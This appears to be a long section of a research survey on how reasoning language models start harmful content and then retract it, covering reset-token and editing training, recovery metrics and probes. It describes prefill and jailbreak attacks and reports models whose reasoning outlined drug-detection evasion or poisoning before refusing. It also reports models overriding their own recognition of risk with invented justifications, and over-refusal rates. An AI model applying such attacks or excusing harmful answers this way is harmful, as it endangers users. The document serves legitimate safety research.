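If the app hides the reasoning, the user sees only "I can't help with that." Judged by that answer alone, the response is an ordinary refusal with nothing to repair, but with the reasoning included it is a repair with a trouble source, an initiation ("Wait") and a successful outcome. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes a real case in which Qwen3-8B's reasoning outlined detailed ways to evade drug detection before the model refused in its answer.

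### Covert repair

The closest human equivalent is covert repair, in which a speaker corrects a word before saying it. Levelt could almost never tell what a speaker was correcting when they hesitated or repeated themselves, or even whether there was an error. He made little use of these cases except as evidence that people check their speech before saying it. Postma and Kolk (1993), in *The covert repair hypothesis*, proposed that speakers also correct errors internally, which could explain many hesitations and repetitions in both ordinary speech and stuttering.

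Written reasoning preserves the original wording, which Levelt never had, so a coder can mark where the harm starts and where the repair begins on the same coding sheet used for answers. Whether the repair is covert depends on who can read the reasoning. In an example from *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a user asked GLM-Z1-9B about poisoning someone's food. Its reasoning covered dosage and ways to mask the taste before the model refused. If the app displays that reasoning or passes it to another program, the refusal comes too late to withhold the harmful content.

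The reasoning is also an incomplete record. A model can change course in its activations without writing anything about it, and the evaluator, like Levelt, cannot observe that change directly in the text. The reasons the model writes down may not be the ones that determine the answer, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* cites earlier studies in which the reasoning was misleading or fabricated. Researchers can at least hold the text fixed to test whether it affects the answer.

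### How much the reasoning decides

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* ran this test on four open models with 2,446 requests, ranging from plainly harmful to borderline. For each request, a model wrote five separate reasoning texts and then five answers from each. A judge that saw only the request and the answer scored compliance from 0 to 1. The table gives the average standard deviation of those scores, which is zero when the scores don't vary.

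| Model | All answers to a request | Answers after the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning text fixed made the answers more consistent in every model, but part of the drop in standard deviation comes from calculating it within small groups. If one answer in 25 complies and the others refuse, the standard deviation over all 25 is about 0.20. If the same answers are split into five groups of five, the average standard deviation within groups is 0.08, even if the reasoning had no influence. Shuffling the answers between reasoning texts would show how much of each drop this explains.

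Individual requests give clearer evidence. The Llama-based DeepSeek model wrote five reasoning texts for a request about identity theft. It complied every time after two of them and refused every time after the other three.

The researchers then picked 32 requests of this kind for each of two models and had the model continue from the end of each sentence in its reasoning. The first sentence was often enough to determine the outcome in the DeepSeek model, while the outcome became predictable more gradually in gpt-oss-20b. This may be because the DeepSeek model learned to reason by imitating a larger model's texts, but the two models also differ in size. Since the researchers chose requests where the outcome depended on the reasoning, the result doesn't show how often an opening sentence matters in general.

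They also swapped the opening sentence of the reasoning. When it was "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the DeepSeek model's compliance averaged 0.98 over 15 continuations. When it was "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average was 0.00. A second DeepSeek model, trained on text from the same larger model, scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two openings. Neither sentence gives a reason to help or refuse, so the reasoning can determine an answer without explaining why the model gives it.

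A written repair can appear in the reasoning after a safe outcome has already become likely, which complicates measurement. Suppose the reasoning contains an unsafe plan, and the first objection to it appears in the tenth sentence. If nearly every continuation sampled after the second sentence ends in a refusal, a refusal was likely well before the objection. Evaluators could record both the sentence where the written repair begins and the earliest sentence after which most continuations end safely.

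### Agreeable openings

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled reasoning from the same two DeepSeek models on harmful requests. The vast majority began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. In one model's final layer, those two words together had nearly all of the probability for the first token.

An opening word is evidence of harm only if it is more common before harmful answers than before refusals. By Bayes' rule,

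P(harm | "Okay") = P("Okay" | harm) · P(harm) / P("Okay")

Suppose that half of all reasoning texts lead to a harmful answer, and that 99% of those and 97% of the rest open with an agreeable word such as "Okay". The chance of harm after an agreeable opening is then 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97), or 50.5%, compared with 50% overall. If a coder marked "Okay" as the start of an unsafe continuation, nearly every refusal would be counted as a successful repair.

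*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* swapped in different opening sentences, all beginning with "Okay" or "Alright". Average compliance ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the rest of the sentence.

Nearly all of the reasoning texts start with "Okay", so the word can't help tell them apart, but replacing it can still change the outcome. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with "Safety", the share of unsafe responses on the StrongREJECT test fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. A neutral replacement would show how much of the effect comes from adding "Safety" and how much from removing "Okay". Starting with a full sentence about thinking of safety first also raised the 8B model's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4%.

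### The sentence that recognises danger

In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning usually begins by restating the request, and that the next sentence, which they call the key sentence, tends to show whether the response will be safe. "Hmm, this is concerning" usually leads to a safe response, while a sentence that starts working on the request usually leads to a harmful one. They checked 30 responses from each of two versions of an 8B DeepSeek model. All 60 began with a restatement, and an informative key sentence followed in 86.7% of responses from the original model and in all responses from a version with safety training.

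The safety-trained model often failed to act on the information in its own restatement of a request. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from cases where the model had complied with a disguised harmful request, then had the same model classify each request from the restatement alone. It classified 80.4% as unsafe. The test included no harmless requests for comparison, so some of that figure may reflect a tendency of the model to label everything unsafe. The Gemma model showed a similar gap between judgment and behavior with harmful prefills.

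SafeKey adds two tasks to ordinary safety training to strengthen the link between the restatement and the key sentence. In the first, small classifiers use the model's activations to predict whether the request is harmful, which pushes the model to represent that information clearly before the key sentence. These classifiers are discarded after training. In the second, the user's request is masked, and the model has to write the key sentence from its restatement alone.

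For the 8B model, the average rate of harmful responses over six test sets fell from 23.2% with ordinary safety training to 16.3% with SafeKey. On one of those sets, which begins the model's response with 20 tokens from a harmful response, the rate fell from 24.0% to 12.4%. The model also answered fewer of XSTest's harmless requests with SafeKey, 78.2% compared with 82.6%. The 7B and 14B models changed in similar ways.

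Most of this improvement is probably prevention, because when the key sentence follows a neutral restatement, there is no harmful text to take back. The 20-token prefills come closer to testing repair, although prefills that short may contain little harm.

### Starting the reasoning with flawed text

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used much longer openings. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from DeepSeek's 1.5B model, the least safe one they tested, and had other models continue from there. They repeated this with reasoning from the much safer 32B model. The table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge considered safe, across 313 harmful requests.

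| Model | No inserted text | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

The average share of safe responses across the four DeepSeek models fell from 58.4% to 37.1% when the flawed opening was inserted. The 32B model was the safest without inserted text, but its score fell the most, to below those of the 14B and Llama-8B models. Safety under normal conditions is again a poor predictor of recovery. The 32B model's score barely changed when the inserted words came from its own reasoning, so the flawed content seems to matter more than the insertion itself.

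These figures don't measure only recovery, because some of the 200-word openings may contain nothing harmful. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located the harm more precisely by running a token-by-token classifier over each model's own reasoning and cutting the text at the first token it flagged. To test recovery, they also started models from their own unsafe reasoning at several depths, so the text matched each model's usual style. Their main purpose was training, and they report that models trained on such cuts recovered about equally well at all the depths they tried.

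A harder test used reasoning in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually and looks less serious than it is. Two DeepSeek models never recovered from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning for safety raised their recovery rates to only 3% and 1%, while training on their own failures raised them to 23.5% and 37%. Models are evidently much less able to abandon harmful reasoning when the harm has no obvious starting point. Human coders would also struggle with these texts.

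An outside prompt can also start the repair, making it an other-initiated self-repair. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a monitor that inserted "Wait, think safely" when the reasoning's safety score fell too low. On one set of attacks, this cut the success rate against the model LlamaV-o1 from 63.3% to 5.7%. Intervening in the first three reasoning steps was usually enough.

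### Three places to measure repair

*Self-ReSET* defines the recovery rate as the share of responses with unsafe reasoning that have a safe answer. This is a useful overall figure, but it does not distinguish models that withdraw a plan in their reasoning from models that only leave it out of the answer. In an example from *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) that looks like the second kind, a model's reasoning explored an unsafe strategy for a dispute with a neighbour, while its answer advised against physical confrontation.

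Three proposed measures would separate these cases:

| Where the repair happens | Responses to count | What counts as a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reasoning | Those with a harmful passage in the reasoning | The reasoning abandons the plan before it ends |
| Between reasoning and answer | Those whose reasoning ends with the plan still in place | The answer contains nothing harmful |
| Within the answer | Those with a harmful passage in the answer | The answer begins to take it back |

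In an invented set of 200 responses with harmful reasoning, the reasoning abandons the harmful plan in 80 (40%). Four of those 80 answers contain harmful instructions anyway, and this 5% relapse rate should be reported separately. Of the other 120 answers, 30 (25%) are safe and 90 are harmful. With the four relapses, that makes 94 harmful answers, and the model begins to take back five of them (about 5%).

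The overall recovery rate is (76 + 30)/200 = 53%. A second model that never abandoned a plan in its reasoning but gave 106 safe answers would also score 53%, but its safety would depend entirely on the step from reasoning to answer. Repair delays also need separate counts for reasoning and answers. If a model drops a plan after 500 tokens of hidden reasoning, the user sees none of it, but 500 harmful tokens in an answer could be a complete set of instructions.

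Evaluators can test repair at each point in a response by controlling the text before it. They can start the reasoning with flawed text to test repair within the reasoning, or put a harmful prefill in the answer after harmless reasoning to test repair within the answer. To test repair between the reasoning and the answer, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire reasoning with flawed text, so the model had to go straight to its answer. A Llama-8B model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning then gave safe answers in 70.3% of cases, compared with 79.2% when it could continue reasoning from a flawed opening. Being able to keep reasoning may have helped, but the full replacement also contained more flawed text.

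Li and colleagues used a similar scheme, scoring reasoning and answers separately for 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. They call unsafe reasoning with a safe answer a "leak" and safe reasoning with an unsafe answer an "escape". In every model, the reasoning was more harmful on average than the answers, but the largest gap was only 0.028 on a five-point scale because most prompts produced little harm at either stage. They labeled each reasoning text as a whole, so the number of leaks doesn't show whether the model abandoned an unsafe plan before the reasoning ended.

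### When the reasoning objects and the answer complies

A model can also identify a risk in its reasoning and still give a harmful answer. Mao, Zhang and colleagues' *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested several models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. For each harmful answer, another model checked whether the reasoning had explicitly identified the risk. The reasoning had done so for most of the harmful answers, including 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's.

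Recognising a risk may still help a model refuse, despite that figure. If a model mentions the risk in almost every response to a harmful request, almost all of its harmful answers will follow such a mention, however often the mention leads to a refusal. Evaluators need to measure how many of the responses that recognise a risk still end in a harmful answer, as a share of all responses that recognise one.

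Mao and colleagues sorted the overrides by how the reasoning justified answering despite the model's own objection. In 57% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning treated a warning as sufficient, and the model answered with a disclaimer. In 37% to 41%, the reasoning reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance by assuming that the user was a student. The rest involved faulty logic, often caused by complicated conditions in the prompt. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found similar invented justifications in models whose reasoning training covered only harmless subjects such as maths and code.

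The warnings count only as adjustments. If the model objected after drafting part of the plan, the case is a failed repair. If it objected before drafting any of it, there was nothing to repair, and coders should record only that the model recognised the risk. *HarmThoughts* (2026) codes these sequences more finely, with 16 categories for the steps in a reasoning text. It describes models that suppress an initial refusal, justify helping and then break the task into steps.

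In many of these cases, the reasoning includes an early objection but later overrides it and ends with a decision to help. The answer carries out that decision, so it doesn't contradict the reasoning as a whole. A stricter mismatch would be reasoning that ends with a decision to refuse, followed by an answer that complies, but no published figure appears to isolate that case. It is probably rare in gpt-oss-20b, whose answers hardly varied once its reasoning was fixed, but answers from the other three models in that experiment varied enough to make it possible. Coders should therefore record the final position in the reasoning as well as the first objection. A monitor that treats any mention of danger as a good sign would pass most of the harmful responses that Mao and colleagues studied.

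### Summaries of the reasoning

Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning. This can keep a harmful draft away from the user, but it also removes most of what an evaluator needs. A summary such as "The model considered the request and decided to decline" could describe a model that refused in the first sentence of its reasoning or one that wrote out a full burglary plan and then dropped it. If the summary leaves out harmful details, outsiders will undercount both leaks and repairs.

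A summary also removes token positions, so nobody can calculate a repair delay from it. It loses the exact wording, which matters when a small change to the opening sentence can reverse the outcome. It might omit an objection that the model later overrode, making a failed repair look like a failure to notice the harm. Outsiders also can't run the resampling and replacement experiments, because those require the original text and a way to make the model continue from it.

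Developers could restore part of this without publishing harmful text. They could label the full reasoning themselves and release labels showing where the harm began, where the repair began, what conclusion the reasoning ended on and whether the answer matched it. Outside researchers could then calculate all three repair rates, though they would have to trust the developer's labels unless an auditor checked a sample against the original reasoning.

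## Training models to retract, and whether the retraction holds

Training on mid-answer refusals gives a model practice at repair, but it leaves the harmful passage in the answer. Three other designs teach the model to discard or replace the passage. They differ in how much text they remove and how much of that text the reader may already have seen.

### Restarting the whole answer

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, from 2024, added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The discarded text stays in the model's input, which may help the model write a safer second attempt.

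The training data came from a public collection of requests, each with one answer labeled safe and one labeled unsafe. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked these labels and rejected about 90% of the pairs, leaving 1,367. The researchers mixed these with 12,260 pairs of ordinary helpful answers.

Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers cut each unsafe answer at random points until the classifier judged the part before the cut unsafe. The model then learned to follow that part with the reset token and the safe answer. If x is the request, u the unsafe opening, r the reset token and y the safe answer, the training minimises

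−log P(r, y | x, u) − log P(y | x)

The first term trains the model to reset after unsafe text, and the second is normal training on safe answers. The unsafe opening appears only as input, so the model isn't trained to write it.

The second stage used preference training, which shows the model two versions of an answer and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better version was an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the worse one was the complete unsafe answer. In others, the better version was an uninterrupted safe answer, and the worse one reset partway through and then became unsafe.

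The table gives results for 1,033 harmful requests.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, ordinary version | Harmful answers, reset version | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, first stage only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, both stages | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, first stage only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, both stages | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

After both stages, Llama reset half of its answers, although the ordinary version gave harmful answers to only about one request in twenty. Either the model now starts many more answers badly because it can discard them, or many resets follow text that needed no repair. In one published example, the model resets after the word "Sure". In another, it politely declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again at greater length. Neither reset has a harmful trouble source, so a coder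 should not count them as repairs of harm.

The training did little to discourage such resets. In the pairs meant to penalise them, the version with the reset always ended in an unsafe answer, so the model could avoid the penalty by staying safe after the reset. The researchers mention pairs that would penalise a reset from one safe answer to another, but did not try them.

If the software waits for the complete answer before displaying it, the reader sees none of the discarded text. If it displays tokens as they arrive, the harmful opening appears on the screen and then disappears, but the reader may have already read or copied it. On the harmful test requests, resets made users wait about one second longer on average for the first word of the final answer. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

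### Replacing only the harmful part

Restarting is wasteful if a model has written pages of good code and one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to edit only the offending passage. The model writes a marker that names the type of violation, such as toxicity, then copies out the harmful passage to identify the words to replace. It then writes a second marker and a safe replacement, and continues the answer.

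For training data, they had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers. Each answer starts normally, turns harmful at some point, and includes a safe version of the harmful sentences. If m₁ and m₂ are the markers, h the harmful passage and s its replacement, the training maximises

log P(m₁, h, m₂, s | x, answer so far)

The model therefore practises writing harmful text, but only as a copy inside an edit.

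If the software holds back the answer until any edits are complete, the reader sees only the corrected version. If it displays the answer immediately, the original passage stays visible at least until the model finishes copying it, so longer passages stay visible longer. The software also has to hide the copy.

Sel and colleagues tested this on 100 answers that began well and broke off partway into a harmful passage. They told a judge model, Gemini 2.0, to count any harmful information in the result, even if the tested model refused to give more. Gemma 2 9B failed 52% of the time after ordinary instruction training, 45% with a reset method, and 9% with the new edits. The 45% may not apply to the reset token, because Sel and colleagues credit the reset method they tested to Qi and colleagues, whose models refuse mid-answer and delete nothing.

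They also checked whether the ability survives further training on 100 harmful examples. One known safeguard keeps the model's first few tokens close to those of the original. With this safeguard, the model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of HEx-PHI requests, but to 80.3% when the answer began with a prefill. Later training can apparently destroy a model's ability to repair its answers while leaving its refusals almost intact. With a new safeguard that protected the editing markers wherever the original model was likely to use them, the rates were 3.3% and 7.7%.

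### Telling the software how much to delete

Copying the harmful passage takes time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model instead outputs the type of violation and a number, and the software deletes that many preceding tokens. This saves about 73 tokens per correction compared with copying.

The researchers, who included several of the BSAFE team, also replaced the training data, because a judge preferred the answers of a model trained on the BSAFE data to those of an ordinary model in only 28.2% of cases. They took good answers and inserted a harmful passage at a plausible point in each. The model learned to issue the delete command with the right number and then continue with the original answer. (The paper's printed formula leaves the inserted passage out of the model's input, presumably by mistake, since the model would then have nothing to delete.)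 With the new data, the judge preferred the trained model's answers in 49.4% of cases.

After this stage, the model practised on answers it wrote itself. A second model, the critic, checked each one and assigned a reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and deletes nothing | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage, but the result is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
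| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves a harmful passage in place | −1 |

A failed repair costs less than no repair, so the model gains something just by starting one. Suppose it has reached the end of an answer, the chance that the last passage is harmful is q, and the chance that a repair would succeed is s. The expected rewards are

delete: q(s − 0.2(1 − s)) − 0.5(1 − q)

leave: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

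Deleting is worthwhile once q is above 44% if 90% of repairs succeed, and once q is above 65% even if every repair fails.

The table compares the result with ordinary instruction training and with the supervised stage alone. The figures are percentages of harmful answers, and the ranges cover five Gemma and Llama models.

| Test | Ordinary training | Supervised stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
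| Evaluators insert harmful text mid-answer | 68–81% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| Harmful requests with nothing inserted | 24–28% | 14–17% | 1–2% |

The supervised stage was enough to make the models recover from inserted text, but it removed only some of the harm in answers they wrote themselves. A model with almost perfect scores on inserted text still gave harmful answers to about one in seven harmful requests. This fits the concern that prefill tests overstate how often models recover from their own lapses.

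The researchers suggest that the second stage also taught models to avoid harm from the start, but this appears to be a small part of the effect, based on their own ablation. In one model, the share of harmful answers fell from 24% with ordinary training to 1% with both stages. It rose to 18% when they blocked the delete command, so deletion accounts for about 17 points of the 23-point drop. When they blocked the command only in the middle of answers, the share was 7%.

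The reader sees a lightly delayed version of the answer, because the software holds the newest tokens in a small buffer so that it can delete them before display. This works only if the buffer is long enough. If the delete command comes d tokens after the start of the harm and the buffer holds b tokens, the number of harmful tokens the reader has already seen is

max(0, d − b)

The invented burglary answer had a repair delay of 73 tokens. With a 50-token buffer, 23 tokens of instructions would appear on the screen before the software removed them. A longer buffer would hide them, but every reader would wait longer for the first word.

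### Measuring the outcome

Most of these results are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. This rate doesn't show whether a model avoided harmful content from the start or began producing it and then repaired the response. The four measures proposed here distinguish these cases.

In an invented set of 1,000 answers, 200 contain a harmful passage. The model begins to repair 120 of those 200. Of these 120, nothing harmful remains in 84, the model returns to the harmful content in 24, and it only adds a warning in 12, leaving the instructions usable. It also takes back 16 of the 800 harmless answers.

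| Measure | Formula | Invented set |
|---|---|---|
| Harm left standing | Answers still harmful at the end / answers with a harmful passage | 116/200 = 58% |
| Success once a repair begins | Successful repairs / repairs begun | 84/120 = 70% |
| Relapse | Returns to harmful content / repairs begun | 24/120 = 20% |
| Needless repair | Harmless answers taken back / harmless answers | 16/800 = 2% |

If i is the share of harmful answers in which a repair begins and s is the success rate once it does, harm left standing is 1 − i·s, which here is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. If h is the share of requests for which the model writes a harmful passage at all, then

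attack success rate = h(1 − i·s)

As a rough example from the ablation, if the model begins a harmful answer to 18% of requests and its final answer is harmful for 1% of requests, i·s is about 94%. This assumes that blocking the delete command changes nothing else about how the model writes.

Harm left standing describes only the final text, so if software displays answers as they are generated, evaluators should also report how many harmful tokens readers saw before the deletion. They should measure relapse over a fixed length of text after the repair begins. Otherwise, a model that begins its repair ten tokens before the end of an answer has little room to relapse, and would look better than one that repairs early and has 500 tokens still to write. For refusals that come before any harmful text, evaluators should report a separate relapse rate, which is the share of these refusals that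 are followed by a relapse.

Needless repairs can outnumber real ones even at a low rate, because harmful passages are rare in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 answers contain a harmful passage and the model repairs 60 of them, a needless repair rate of 0.5% would add about 500 repairs of harmless text. A needless refusal is worse for the user than a restart that produces an equally good answer, because the user loses the answer instead of waiting an extra second for it.

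### Repairs that begin and fail

Published totals sometimes show that repairs failed even when nobody counted the failures. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* tested its models against AutoDAN, an attack that wraps a harmful request in a long, persuasive prompt. Llama reset in 84.5% of its answers, yet 37.0% ended up harmful. These figures add up to 121.5%, so at least 21.5% of answers contained a reset and still ended up harmful, which means at least a quarter of the resets failed. The paper's finding that text after a reset is almost always safe evidently does not extend to AutoDAN.

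Users can also ask again. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each harmful request, the reset version of Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 16% of requests, compared with 66% for the ordinary version. That 16% is still much higher than the reset version's rate when only one answer is sampled per request.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether training improves repairs or only makes them more common. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses that drift off topic, followed by a correction ("Wait, that's not quite right") and a proper answer. They mixed these with normal responses in nine proportions, from 10% to 90% corrections, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture. They trained only on the text from the correction onwards, so the models weren't trained to drift. They then steered each version off topic, with the steering strength set so that first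 attempts were about equally poor.

The more corrections the training data contained, the more often the model restarted. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat, even though the fine-tuning used the same 38 questions as the test and the model had therefore been trained on good answers to all of them.

This could mean that the model learned to produce the form of a correction without getting better at correcting. The steering may also have limited the second attempt, since it stayed on throughout and was not part of the training. McKenzie and colleagues treat the result as coming from one recipe on one small model, and it concerns irrelevant text, not harmful text. It still shows that an increase in restarts is weak evidence that a model has become better at repair.

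In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang and colleagues train a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning and reward it only for the final answer. They argue that corrections written in advance generalise poorly because they cover few of the mistakes a model makes, and those mistakes change during training. Their method stores the model's latest unsafe reasoning, drops the oldest examples as new ones arrive, and has the model continue from them. A safe answer gets a reward of 1, while an unsafe answer or a refusal of a harmless request gets 0. Unlike the delete-command rewards, this reward gives no partial credit for a failed repair, so a model gains nothing by writing "wait" if its answer is still unsafe.

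### Refusals that turn into harmful answers

A model can also relapse after refusing at the start of an answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on harmful code examples. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped them by the probability that the model initially assigned to a refusal.

| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Harmful text after the refusal |
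|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Even when the model was almost certain to begin with a refusal, it went on to produce harmful text in more than two thirds of cases. The relapse rate appears to fall as the initial preference for refusal gets stronger, but the difference between the two larger groups could easily be due to chance.

The model refused before it had written anything harmful, so these answers are not failed repairs. Models usually keep refusing once they start, but these answers show that they may not after harmful fine-tuning. An evaluator who checked only the first few words would have recorded most of these answers as safe.

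Harmful fine-tuning did not remove the information models need to recognise a harmful request. Tian and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in three models after harmful fine-tuning. In the later layers, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time. The same models complied with about 97% to 98% of the requests in one harmful-code test. But the probes used activations from the end of the request, so they can't show whether a model detects harm in its own answer.

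The remedy adds eight fixed safety examples to the fine-tuning. One part of the training keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to the original model's, and another trains it on complete refusals. Using both worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test, which suggests that starting a refusal and continuing it need separate training.

### Safety talk and safe answers

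Bach and colleagues tested Qwen-3-8B on 384 harmful requests from AdvBench, prefilling each answer with harmful text. They recorded whether each answer reasoned explicitly about safety and whether it was harmful, then trained the model further and repeated the test.

| Qwen-3-8B | Harmful, among answers that reasoned about safety | Harmful, among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 136 of 145 (94%) | 233 of 239 (97%) |
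| After further training | 35 of 231 (15%) | 28 of 153 (18%) |

They conclude that the original model usually reasoned about safety only after the harmful text, and that the trained model reasoned in time to prevent it. The counts don't establish this, because they don't record whether the reasoning or the harmful text came first within an answer. They also don't show that the reasoning made much difference. Both before and after training, answers containing safety reasoning were only three or four percentage points less likely to be harmful than the others, whereas training reduced the rate of harmful answers by about 79 points in each group.

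The method contained no examples of retraction. It penalised tokens that the base model still preferred in harmful contexts, and trained the model to imitate an exaggerated version of its own safety training. For each token, the target score was

1.2 × (safety-trained model's score) − 0.2 × (base model's score)

The share of answers that reasoned about safety still rose from 38% to 60%. A model can therefore discuss safety more often and give fewer harmful answers without one change causing the other. An evaluator who saw only the number of safe answers with reasoning rise from 9 to 196 might credit the reasoning with an improvement that occurred equally without it.

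### How training changes the timing

Suppose a model began its repairs 80 tokens into the harmful text before retraining and 20 tokens into it afterward. The model may now detect harm earlier, but training can also shorten the delay without making the model better at recognizing harm.

The model learns from the training examples where a correction should start. In the reset method, corrections started at a point where Llama Guard 2 already classified the text as unsafe. In *Self-ReSET*, they started at the first token that another classifier flagged. With a stricter classifier, the model would practise starting earlier, and its delays would probably shorten. To reproduce that timing on new text, the model has to recognise some cue in the text, but the cue could be a subject or phrase that was common in the training set.

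Rewards can also affect when a model deletes a passage. With the rewards for the delete command and a 90% success rate, deleting a passage has a higher expected reward than keeping it once the chance of harm exceeds 44%. If the penalty for a needless deletion were 2 instead of 0.5, the threshold would rise to about 61%. The higher threshold would favor waiting for stronger evidence, even if the model's estimate of harm were the same.

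With the reset method, developers can change the timing without training by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score before the software picks the next token. If a model has a 10% chance of resetting at each token of a harmful passage, it resets after 10 tokens on average. Subtracting 2 from the score multiplies the odds by e⁻², or about 0.135, which lowers the chance to about 1.5% and raises the average to about 68 tokens. The subtraction doesn't change the model's activations for any given text.

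Training may also make "wait" more likely everywhere, which would explain the extra restarts in the fine-tuned Llama. Evaluators can check for this by comparing hazards in harmful and harmless text. Here are three invented versions of a model:

| Model | Chance of retracting per token, harmful text | Chance per token, harmless text | Ratio | Average delay in harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 tokens |
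| After training, version A | 3% | 0.3% | 10 | 33 tokens |
| After training, version B | 3% | 0.1% | 30 | 33 tokens |

Versions A and B have the same repair delay in harmful text. But version A has become more likely to retract any text, harmful or harmless, while version B has become better at distinguishing the two.

Version B could still be relying on familiar words. A harder test would use harmful text on subjects absent from the training data, and harmless text that uses the same words, such as a locksmith's explanation of how a customer's lock failed. If version B's ratio falls back to 10 on this test, most of the apparent improvement came from cues specific to the training examples.

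## What repair timing shows about internal safety representations

Training can shorten a model's repair delay without making it better at detecting harm, and a model that detects harm well may still repair late. A late repair has three main explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

Under *late recognition*, the model's activations don't represent the passage as harmful until shortly before the repair, so better detection would help. Under *recognition without action*, the activations represent the harm early, perhaps while the model is still processing the request, but the model keeps writing. Developers would then need to strengthen the link between detecting harm and stopping. Under *reaction to the text*, the model responds to harmful wording only after it becomes part of the input, much as it would if somebody else had written it, and begins a repair once enough of that wording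 has built up. Only a buffer or a filter could then keep the first harmful words from the reader.

A probe that scores harm at every token should produce a different curve in each case.

| Explanation | Score before the harmful passage | Score during the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Late recognition | Low | Stays low even after a careful reader could see the harm, then rises just before the repair |
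| Recognition without action | Often high already | High from the first harmful words, with no repair for many tokens |
| Reaction to the text | Low | Rises step by step as the text reveals more harm, and does the same for identical words in a prefill |

### The lag from signal to repair

Let o be the first harmful token, r the token where the repair begins, and a the token where the probe's score first crosses a chosen threshold, which is the probe's first alarm. The repair delay then splits into two parts:

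r − o = (a − o) + (r − a)

The term a − o is the time the model takes to detect the harm, and it is negative if the alarm comes before the harmful passage. The term r − a is the *lag* from alarm to repair.

In the invented burglary answer, the harm starts at token 17 and the repair at token 90, so the repair delay is 73 tokens regardless of when the alarm comes. If the alarm comes at token 82, 65 tokens after the harm starts, the lag from alarm to repair is 8 tokens, which suggests late recognition. If the alarm comes at token 5, the lag is 85 tokens, which suggests recognition without action.

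As with repair delay, an average lag between the probe's alarm and the repair would leave out every answer in which the model represented the harm internally but never stopped. Evaluators should therefore calculate the hazard of repair from the alarm onwards. They should count repairs with no earlier alarm separately, because the probe missed whatever triggered them.

No published study appears to measure this lag for harmful text. Several measure one side of it, usually the signal.

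### Reading harm in the middle of an answer

Chat software places a few markers, called header tokens, at the start of each of the model's turns. Safety training has taught models to decide at this point whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues inserted a fresh header partway through answers and trained a probe on the activations at one of its tokens to distinguish 20,000 harmless answers from 10,000 harmful ones. They sampled the answers every 25 tokens, up to a length of 500. Across several model families, the probe classified more than 99.5% of held-out samples correctly. Probes on the last token the model had written did consistently worse.

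In Llama-3.1-8B, the header activations for harmful and harmless answers overlapped just after the request and moved further apart as the answers got longer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes more aware of harm during the answer but does not act on that awareness in ordinary generation.

The insertion could instead prompt a new judgement. A header closes the answer and opens another turn. When the model processes the header, it can draw on all the earlier text, and it may be assessing that text for the first time. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) explicitly prompts such a judgement by asking a model about its own partial answer and comparing the probabilities of the words "harmful" and "harmless". The reply shows that the model can judge the text when asked, but not whether it was already doing so.

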